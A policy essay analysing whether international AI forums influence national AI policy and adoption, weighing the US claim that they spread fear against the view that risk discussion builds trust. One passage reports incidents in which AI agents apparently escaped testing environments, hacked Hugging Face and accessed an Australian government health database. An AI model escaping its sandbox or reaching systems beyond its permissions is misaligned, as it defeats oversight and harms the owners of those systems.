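# Does international discussion of AI risk shape national AI policy and the pace of adoption?

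## What the international AI forums are for and what powers they have

Governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in at least seven international forums, and they disagree about what effect these discussions have. US officials say the forums spread fear and so hold back AI adoption. Others reply that frank discussion of risk builds the trust that adoption depends on, or doubt that the forums change much either way.

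A multilateral forum is a standing body or recurring meeting in which many governments discuss a subject. Most forums that deal with AI cannot bind the governments that take part. They produce principles, reports, declarations and voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no court or agency can enforce. Any effect they have on how people and firms use AI must therefore be largely indirect.

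### Seven forums and their legal force

The oldest of the texts is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies. Better known as the OECD AI Principles, it contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process. The process's main product is a code of conduct with eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

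Later that year Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the fifth will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written an AI treaty, and the United Nations has set up a yearly Dialogue and a scientific panel. The newest body is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

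| Forum | Founded | Members | Stated purpose | Does its output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | OECD members and other governments that adhere | Foster innovation and trust in AI | No; adherents make a political commitment |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | The G7, with 66 countries and regions in a "Friends Group" | Discuss opportunities and risks of generative AI; promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems | No; companies choose whether to follow the code |
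| AI summits | November 2023 | No fixed membership; the host invites | Discuss AI's opportunities and risks for society | No; declarations and voluntary commitments |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | 21 signatories, among them the US, the UK, Japan and the EU | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for parties that ratify, once it is in force |
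| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN member states; companies, academics and civil society take part | Discuss cooperation, share practice, help close digital divides | No |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding members | Widen access to AI, align rules and standards, address risks together | Members will owe duties to the organisation once the agreement is in force |

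The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to law. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains that earlier texts were soft law, whereas this one places legal obligations on the states that ratify it. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the Council of Europe. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

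Even a party that ratifies the treaty keeps considerable freedom in how it applies it. Norway declared it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures" for them, and the EU said it would rely on its own AI Act.

WAICO is also based on a treaty, though its members' firmest duties are to the organisation itself. They must pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before leaving. According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, a Council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, at which point two countries would make a quorum, and Magliveras worries that such a small organisation would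 amount to a bilateral arrangement. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Magliveras speculates that WAICO, which is still in preparation, might one day issue binding principles without a further treaty.

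The two treaties have attracted almost entirely different countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 WAICO members. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none is in the G7. Georgia is the only one that has also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

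Everything else in the table depends on goodwill and reputation. JD Supra's *AI Watch* notes that governments are expected to try to follow OECD recommendations but face no penalty if they don't. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how far companies follow the Hiroshima code. The resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites organisations to describe their own practices in public. Seventeen did so in the first batch in April 2025, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and a preparatory school, and the total had reached 25 by May 2026. CAIDP, a member of the process's partner community, welcomed the reports but told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity that human rights require.

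### Five functions

The founding texts are wordy and their aims overlap, but most of what they describe falls under five functions.

The UN Scientific Panel pools evidence. Its 40 members review existing research, without doing experiments of their own, and publish one report a year. A ministry without AI specialists can consult this report instead of relying on a company or a larger neighbour. To guard against capture, the panel's rules require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, bar UN employees from serving, and allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer.

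The OECD Principles are the obvious example of an agreement on principles. Under them, for example, AI systems should be robust and secure, and people adversely affected by a system should get enough information to challenge its output. The wording is broad enough for governments with very different laws to accept. Within weeks of the OECD adopting them in 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, welcomed principles drawn from them.

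Making rules compatible is duller work, but it may matter more. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an "AI system". The changes included replacing the word "real" with "physical" to match other international texts. Shared wording matters because a definition determines which products a law covers, and a company that sells in ten countries would much rather meet one definition than a different one in each.

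According to SESEC, WAICO's first priority is helping poorer countries build capacity. It plans training, joint research and policy exchanges, and a platform to match countries that want AI services with suppliers. Of the five functions, this one is the most directly relevant to adoption, meaning the shares of people, firms and public bodies that use existing AI systems. If the training and the platform succeed, adoption in member countries should rise.

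Governments also meet to coordinate on dangers that cross borders. For example, a criminal in one country can misuse a model that a company built in another, and neither government can deal with that alone. At Bletchley Park, the United States, China and others agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models.

Several of the forums name AI adoption as a goal, in addition to warning about AI. The preamble to the OECD text describes trustworthiness as "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". In June 2025 G7 leaders launched an AI Adoption Roadmap and used the Hiroshima process as the basis of its section on trust. These goals don't settle the dispute, because a forum that aims to speed adoption could still slow it, for instance if the public hears only the warnings. The forums' charters are also a poor guide to how much time they spend on risk, which has to be counted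 directly.

### One mandate in detail

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel in a single resolution, A/RES/79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. World leaders had promised both bodies a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), as the resolution is titled, the Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The list of topics has seven entries:

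- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including poorer countries' access to AI applications and computing power
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The word "risks" appears once in the resolution, in the paragraph on the Panel. The Dialogue's mandate does not mention risks, though a discussion of safe systems or human rights would almost certainly involve them.

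Governments and other participants in the Dialogue meet once a year for at most two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. The Panel presents its report. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted for months across several continents, held the two-day session in Geneva in July 2026 and released an 18-page summary in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary is the co-chairs' own account, and the resolution does not require governments to endorse it.

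The Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to regulate AI. It had none to give, because under the UN Charter its own resolutions on such matters are recommendations to states. The Dialogue cannot write rules, license or test models, inspect companies, hear complaints, impose penalties or require governments to report on what they have done since the last meeting. Military AI is outside its remit. The secretariat must work within existing UN resources, and help with travel for delegates from developing countries depends on donations. The Assembly may also reconsider both bodies' terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so neither is guaranteed to continue.

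The mandate comes closest to policy in its instructions for the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, points out that the UN claims legitimacy because every country takes part on formally equal terms, but a text that every country can accept tends towards the lowest common denominator.

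Magliveras is harsher, arguing that the current UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate it. That seems right about this mandate, which gives the Dialogue no authority to start treaty talks. Governments could still open them by a separate resolution, as they did for the cybercrime convention that the Assembly adopted in 2024.

### How talk could reach the people who use AI

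A forum without legal power might still affect adoption, and there are two main routes by which it could:

- **Policy route:** forum talk → national AI policy → adoption
- **Belief route:** forum talk → what people and firms believe → adoption

National AI policy here means a government's strategies, laws, orders, institutions and spending on AI. On the policy route, a minister might come home from a summit and set up an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks), draft a rule on the use of AI in hiring, or pay for training. The measure then makes AI harder or easier to use. The belief route needs no government action. A hospital manager might put off buying a diagnostic tool after reading that experts at a UN meeting warned of serious errors, or buy one after reading that governments have agreed on how to test such tools.

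Either route can therefore raise or lower adoption, and the two may have opposite effects in the same country. Each also depends on two links, from the forum to national policy and from that policy to the use of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a summit raises the chance of a country passing a restrictive rule from 50 to 60 per cent, and that the rule lowers the share of firms using AI by two percentage points. The summit's expected effect is a tenth of that reduction, or 0.2 percentage points, which few surveys of firms could detect. Evidence for only one of the links doesn't show that a forum changed the use of AI.

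The first link of the policy route is an example of policy diffusion, the political science term for the process by which other governments or international bodies influence a government's policy choices. The OECD supports this process through its online AI Policy Observatory, which keeps a live database of national strategies and policies so that officials drafting a law can see what their peers have done. In 2024 the OECD reviewed its own Principles and concluded that they provide a "significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking. This is the OECD's assessment of its own work, and a government can refer to a text without having changed its policy because of it.

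National policies may also grow more alike for reasons unrelated to forums, for example because every government is reacting to the same products. Researchers call this policy convergence, whatever its cause. To tell whether diffusion caused the convergence, they need a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the forum or the warning.

The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention and applies it to companies through the AI Act, but it would almost certainly have had that law without the convention. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, before the roughly two years of treaty negotiation that GPPi describes, and the act dates from June 2024, three months before the treaty opened for signature. The influence may even have run the other way, with European negotiators bringing ideas from their draft law to the talks. That would be reverse causation,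 in which national policy shapes what a forum produces.

### Adoption and frontier development

The complaint that forums hold back the use of AI concerns adoption, while many of the gravest warnings concern frontier development, the building of more capable AI models by leading companies. In September 2026 the Center on International Cooperation described a sharp public debate in which prominent researchers and technology executives warned about increasingly capable systems and disagreed over whether to slow their development. A person can want to slow frontier development and still want far more clinics and small firms to use existing AI.

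Policies can also affect AI development and adoption separately. If a government required companies to pass safety tests before releasing any model more capable than today's, the next model might arrive months late, but schools and businesses could still keep using the current ones or start using them. A ban on AI in classrooms would immediately cut adoption among pupils and teachers without changing the laboratories' training schedules.

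Frontier AI development and adoption are loosely connected. Better models attract more users, so a long delay at the frontier would postpone some uses, and revenue from users helps to pay for the next model. But a firm that has not adopted the tools of two years ago is waiting for something other than a newer model, perhaps staff who know how to use the tools or a manager willing to take responsibility for mistakes.

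The forums' texts apply to different stages between the development and use of AI. The Hiroshima code is for organisations that develop advanced systems, so if it slows anything, it is most likely to slow the release of new models. The OECD Principles also cover those who only operate AI, so they could affect ordinary offices. Evidence for a claim therefore has to come from the stage the claim is about. Proof that a summit persuaded a laboratory to test its models for longer would not show that any clinic had gone without AI, and a fall in the share of firms using AI would not measure the speed of frontier development.

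## The view that the forums spread fear and slow adoption

Officials in the second Trump administration press this complaint hardest. Their fullest statement of it is a speech by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He gave it on 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

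Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the summits' move from talk of safety to talk of action and then impact, but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic. He said that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and he named one, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He wanted hope to replace that fear, and warned that the world might neglect AI as it had neglected nuclear power. He added that an AI policy focused on safety and speculative risks weakens competition, protects incumbents and cuts developing countries off from much of the AI economy.

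The point about incumbents is familiar from debates on regulation. Safety paperwork may cost about the same for a large company as for a start-up, so an expense the large company barely notices may stop the start-up from launching. Buyers, including those in countries with no large AI companies, then have fewer products to choose from and pay more for them.

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). Turning Point USA's *Vice President JD Vance Speaks at AI Summit in Paris* quotes him as saying that conferences on new technologies are often "too risk averse". The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

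Vance's main target was regulation, above all Europe's. He said a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks" it requires (Voice of America, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, 2025). He conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025). More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

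The view also has supporters outside government. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle. This is roughly the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people may use it widely.

In September 2025 Kratsios made this argument to the UN Security Council, describing fixations on social equity, "climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as dangers to progress (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Earlier in the meeting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had told the Council that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", presumably the sort of statement Kratsios had in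 mind. The US has never objected to all mention of risk, and Kratsios himself said that improper use of AI could erode deterrence and reinforce systems of political control.

### The argument in five premises

No US official has set the argument out in order. Assembled from the speeches, in as strong a form as they allow, it runs like this:

1. International forums dwell on speculative risks.
2. This alarms governments and the public.
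3. Alarmed governments regulate, and alarmed people and firms hold back.
4. Adoption suffers as a result, most of all in developing countries.
5. The loss is greater than the harm that the caution prevents.

The argument has some force even without data. An official who approves an AI tool will be blamed if it injures a patient, but not for the patients it would have helped if the ministry had approved it two years sooner. This already makes officials cautious, and warnings of catastrophe make them more so. A small ministry with no AI specialists is also poorly placed to question a warning published under the UN's name.

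Showing that forums dwell on speculative risk would require defining "speculative" in advance and counting how often such risks appear in the speeches, agendas and reports of several forums. Individual quotations that support the claim are easy to find. In June 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" (United Nations, *AI Governance*, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in July by saying that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without their consent (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026). But a critic of Kratsios could collect hopeful quotations from the same meetings.

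The Global Dialogue is a weak example for Kratsios's claim, because it had barely begun when he named it in February 2026 and could hardly have been maintaining an atmosphere of any kind. Its first session was still more than four months away. The UN had held a launch meeting in September 2025, which the United States did not attend, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. His remark makes more sense as a criticism of UN debates on AI in general, or as a forecast that Guterres's opening speech in July partly bore out.

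The range of risks that count as speculative is also shrinking. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two cases that came up at the UN in September 2026. The Scientific Panel recounted how OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia's prime minister then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Neither incident was a catastrophe, but governments could now draw on experience when discussing agents that escape control.

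The spread of alarm is harder to trace than the spread of discussion. A researcher would need to question officials and members of the public shortly before and after a major meeting, and compare those who had heard about it with similar people who had not. Most people have probably never heard of the Global Dialogue. They may still see its warnings in the news, but they also see many others, some of them from the companies that build AI. Vance criticized such talk from the industry in Paris, saying that too many of its leaders miss the point when they talk about "this fear of replacing workers", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

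Governments may also be worried about AI before they arrive at the forums. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. AI had spread through most of those countries in the meantime, and presidents and ministers probably brought a good deal of worry from home. To that extent, national concern shapes the international discussion rather than the reverse.

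Alarm spread by the forums could slow adoption through the policy route, by influencing governments, or through the belief route, by influencing the public. The argument needs only one of these to hold. Evidence for the policy route would be a restrictive rule that a country would not have passed without the forum, ideally documented in drafts or minutes from inside the ministry. Evidence for the belief route would be a finding that people and firms who have heard the warnings use AI less than similar people and firms who have not.

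A remark at the Geneva Dialogue gives this view a little support. A panellist who works on putting AI into use across industries said that when entrepreneurs hear the word "governance", they first think that "it may potentially slow down the deployment or innovation" (transcript, United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). This was an impression of how people react to the prospect of rules rather than to warnings. The panellist went on to argue that good governance could help responsible AI spread faster.

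Some governments at the centre of the UN's work on AI have not been frightened away from the technology. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue, and Costa Rica helped to lead the negotiations that created it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that both countries joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026. They joined at a meeting in Washington where the United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Signing is easy, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that a government can take part in both the UN's work and US-led initiatives.

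Showing that the forums slow adoption would require comparing AI use in broadly similar countries that differ in how far the forums' warnings reached them or changed their laws. This comparison is especially difficult in developing countries, because many other things hold adoption down. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Geneva meeting that AI diffusion stood at 27 per cent in the Global North and 15 per cent in the Global South. A shortage of money, skills or electricity could produce that gap even if the UN's discussions had no effect.

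Caution could be justified even if it were proven to reduce adoption, depending on how much harm it prevents. In a hypothetical case, a delay that costs a country $1 billion is worthwhile if it removes a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster, because the expected saving is $2 billion. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected saving is $200 million, which is less than the delay costs. Nobody has reliable estimates of these figures for most of the risks that the forums discuss, and the US speeches contain none. When Vance said that some safety concerns remain valid, he in effect conceded that some caution is justified even if it slows adoption.

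The caution also has to be the kind that could prevent the disaster, and the US officials have a good point here. Keeping an AI tool out of a clinic does almost nothing to stop a laboratory from losing control of a new model. If warnings about frontier development frighten ordinary users away from existing tools, users lose the benefits and the world is hardly any safer.

### What Kratsios says holds adoption back

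Later in the New Delhi speech, Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck" in realising AI's potential. He thought it was limited in the United States mainly by a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation. Policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest, he said, "are necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", and he promised support for national legislation to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship. He also said firms need to know that future rules will develop sensibly from current ones, and he thought governments could best provide this certainty by updating existing rules sector by sector.

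Other developed countries have similar problems, according to Kratsios. Developing countries also face a shortage of the technical skill to use AI well and the cost of data centres, chips and power.

Forum talk is not on the list, and the programmes he announced would not address it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a new fund at the World Bank, financing from several US agencies, Peace Corps volunteers to help foreign governments use AI in public services, and standards meant to give the public confidence in AI agents. These are sensible responses to a lack of money, skill and trust, which suggests that gloomy talk at international forums is not a main reason why clinics in poor countries go without AI.

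Forum talk might lie behind the main limits Kratsios listed, by making the public distrustful and regulators unpredictable, but he did not say so. His sentence about isolating developing countries is about the focus of AI policy. A listener could easily connect it to the sentence about fearful forums, which comes shortly before it, but he never said that the forums had produced the policy. He also asked for clear rules, so he was not objecting to rules as such.

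The administration had a chance to make its complaint in July 2026 at the Geneva Dialogue, the forum Kratsios had named. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in his office. According to Richardson, who attended, she said that governments are key adopters of AI, have an essential role in establishing public trust, and should treat industry as a full partner. Tanner and colleagues summarise her remarks as emphasising "adoption, economic growth, and liberty-preserving deployment". Neither account mentions fear, but little can be concluded from that, because both are short paraphrases and guests are often politer about a conference while they are there. Kratsios had called in New Delhi for hope in place of fear, but the practical measures he offered for adoption were money, technical help, standards and clear rules.

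### From fear to adoption through trust

A defender of this view can best connect the two halves of the New Delhi speech by arguing that forum warnings frighten people, which makes them trust AI less and therefore slower to use it. Kratsios himself supported the last step when he named trust as a limit on US adoption. His administration had taken the same position in July 2025, at an event with him in Washington. The host's summary, Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), describes adoption as "rooted in trust", which the administration hoped to build through better communication, more robust evaluation of models and sharing information about security vulnerabilities.

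The argument is weakest in its earlier steps, from the forums' warnings to lower trust. Warnings might lower trust, but they might also raise it if people conclude that somebody competent is watching the risks. Airline passengers know that investigators publish reports on crashes, and most of them still fly. At the UN in February 2026, Britain's delegate also called trust essential to the wide use of AI while supporting the Scientific Panel. Both sides can therefore agree that trust drives adoption and still disagree about how the forums affect trust.

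Even if warnings do lower trust in AI, a defender of this view would still have to show that the forums account for a noticeable part of the distrust, which can also come from people's own bad experiences with chatbots, their worries about work and the news. The defender would then have to show that distrust changes behaviour. An employee may distrust an AI tool and still use it every day because the employer insists.

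The administration's own plans for building trust involve discussing risk, since evaluating models and sharing vulnerabilities means looking for faults and telling other people about them. The disagreement therefore seems to be about which risks deserve attention and who should discuss them. US officials are comfortable with national bodies discussing child safety or security flaws, but not with UN bodies discussing the loss of human control. To support their position on adoption, they would need evidence that warnings about loss of control put people off AI in a way that warnings about child safety or security flaws do not. A researcher could test this by showing one group a UN statement on loss of control, another a statement on child safety and a third nothing, then recording how many people in each group take up an AI tool over the following months.

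### The objection to central control

The administration also objects to the forums for a reason that doesn't depend on their tone. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance has to serve particular people with particular needs, "and so it must be local". "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. Five months earlier, he had told the Security Council that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest".

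CSIS also finds a strategic motive. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, accuses many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and warns of Chinese influence over these efforts. The US government would prefer to spread its standards by exporting its technology.

Sovereignty explains the US vote on the Scientific Panel better than fear does. The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Only Paraguay voted with it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the Panel but had serious reservations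 about the Russian nominee's links to state institutions.

The US delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle the development" of advanced technologies. Even that last remark is about developing AI and doesn't address whether people would use existing AI less.

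Surveys of AI use could not refute this objection, because a government could refuse to let the UN set its rules even if UN warnings had put nobody off using AI. The objection is about power, and at present the Panel can only assess research and the Dialogue is limited to discussion. US officials are worried about what might come next. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Such drift is possible, since voluntary principles sometimes become law.

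The administration accepts some international agreements on AI. The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD Principles in 2019, and the current one made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents in 2026. But it opposes giving an international body authority over national rules, and in New Delhi Kratsios urged other countries to stay out of efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Calling some efforts purely symbolic fits badly with the complaint that the forums slow adoption, since a purely symbolic forum could slow the use of AI only indirectly.

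## The view that discussing risk builds the trust adoption needs

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke about fear in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a different session from Kratsios. He summed up his message as "Less hype, less fear", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) quotes him as saying that science-led governance "is not a brake on progress" but "an accelerator for solutions". Like Kratsios, Guterres wanted less fear, but he expected international study and discussion of AI's risks to reduce it. The OECD, the European Union and some AI companies take much the same position.

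Supporters of this view reason that people and firms use a technology when they trust it. To trust it with good reason, they need to know roughly what might go wrong and believe that somebody has taken precautions. Governments can gather the evidence and agree on precautions more easily together than alone. Supporters conclude that discussing risk in international forums speeds adoption, or at least the kind that lasts. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stated the central step at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026: "no innovation in AI without adoption, and no adoption without trust" (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

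Countries could save a lot of money by sharing safety tests of AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing one model thoroughly costs $2 million. If 50 countries each tested the same ten models, they would spend $1 billion, but one shared set of tests would cost $20 million. In practice, most small countries would not run such tests at all, so sharing would give them evidence they would otherwise lack.

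Supporters of this view accept some delay. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, said in New Delhi that without public trust "even the most powerful AI tools will struggle to gain broad adoption". He concluded that developers and governments should occasionally slow down or pause to test, audit and share information, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Slow growth in AI use this year would not refute him, since he could reply that the benefit will come later. A fair test would have to specify in advance how long to wait for that benefit.

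In these speeches, "trust" covers public confidence, firms' knowledge of what the law requires, and the absence of a disaster that would turn people against AI. Each affects adoption through different people, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Trust among the public

Most people cannot check an AI system for themselves, just as they cannot check the paint on a toy for lead. They buy the toy because they assume that somebody has checked it. Guterres made this comparison when he opened the Geneva Dialogue, as reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He proposed a pledge under which no company would offer children an AI system without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. If parents knew that a tutoring program had passed such tests, more of them might let their children use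 it. Public discussion helps because people learn from it which dangers the tests cover. The OECD, in the preamble to its Principles, describes a well-informed public debate as necessary for capturing AI's benefits.

Guterres also told the Dialogue that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account". He repeated the point to the Security Council in November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Nuclear energy is an odd example, because its accidents damaged public support. Aviation and medicine are better examples, but they show only that trusted technologies have strict oversight, not that the oversight created the trust. Passengers may trust airliners mainly because they rarely crash, though oversight is probably part of the reason crashes are rare.

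Guterres also said in the Geneva speech that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. He said the guardrails are not yet in place, so a billion people started using AI without them, which is awkward for the view that adoption needs trust. A defender could reply that trying a chatbot carries little risk because the user can ignore the answer, whereas a hospital that relies on AI to read scans is responsible for every error. Trust would then matter mainly where mistakes do serious harm. This narrower claim is more plausible, and it still covers many of the uses that governments care most about.

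The view that discussing risk builds public trust would be hard to maintain if an experiment found that people who had heard about both AI's risks and the safeguards against them were no more willing to use AI for medical advice than people who had heard about neither. It would also be hard to maintain if patients in a country with strict, well-publicised testing refused AI as often as patients in a similar country without such testing.

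Trusting a product is also different from the product deserving trust. Peter Mattson of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, said in New Delhi that doubts about reliability limit adoption more than lack of capability does (Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone*). Cormann similarly said that AI agents, which half of developers in recent surveys plan to use, need better security, privacy and accuracy to support further adoption (Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). Engineers can make those improvements without a forum, but it is harder to arrange common ways of measuring them, which Mattson thought necessary for trust.

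### Legal clarity for firms that work across borders

Even when the public would happily use an AI product, a company's lawyers may delay it because they don't know which tests a foreign regulator will require or who pays if the product fails. In New Delhi, Guterres gave the example of a local start-up that could expand abroad with confidence if countries shared benchmarks. In Geneva, he warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects nobody.

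Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, illustrated the problem with an example from her earlier work on the country's airport. The blast from an Airbus A380 at take-off means the next aircraft has to keep a greater distance. Air traffic managers need research, tests and simulations to set that distance, and an airline faces difficulties if every country it flies to sets a different one. Longer gaps also mean fewer flights from the same runway. Teo acknowledged that safety policies always involve trade-offs, but expected shared standards to create a foundation of trust for using AI more widely.

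The EU presents its own law as a working example. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI Act replaces 27 different national regulations with one set of safety rules for 450 million people. "Safety is in the interest of business," she said. Viola told the Geneva Dialogue that industry itself was asking for trust. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives them both some support. The company calls confidence in AI's reliability and security "an essential prerequisite" to broad adoption and wants interoperable standards across borders. But Microsoft's support is not neutral, because it is the kind of incumbent that Kratsios thinks safety policy protects.

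Clear rules can also be strict. A uniform ban on AI in hiring, for example, would be clear but would end that use. Legal clarity speeds adoption only if firms gain more from knowing the requirements than they lose by meeting them. European leaders evidently had doubts about that balance. Von der Leyen promised in the same speech to cut red tape, and President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe would simplify its approach and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Leaders can want common rules and still simplify them, but firms that expect the rules to change again may keep waiting.

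If this version of the argument is right, firms should launch AI products sooner and in more countries after those countries make their rules compatible. The argument would be weaker if launches did not speed up, or if firms expanded just as quickly between countries whose rules still conflicted. It depends little on public opinion or warnings of catastrophe, because officials could agree on definitions and test methods without press coverage.

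### Preventing accidents that would set AI back

A serious accident with one AI system could put people off many others, and governments might respond by banning unrelated uses. Precautions that slow adoption a little now could therefore increase it over twenty years.

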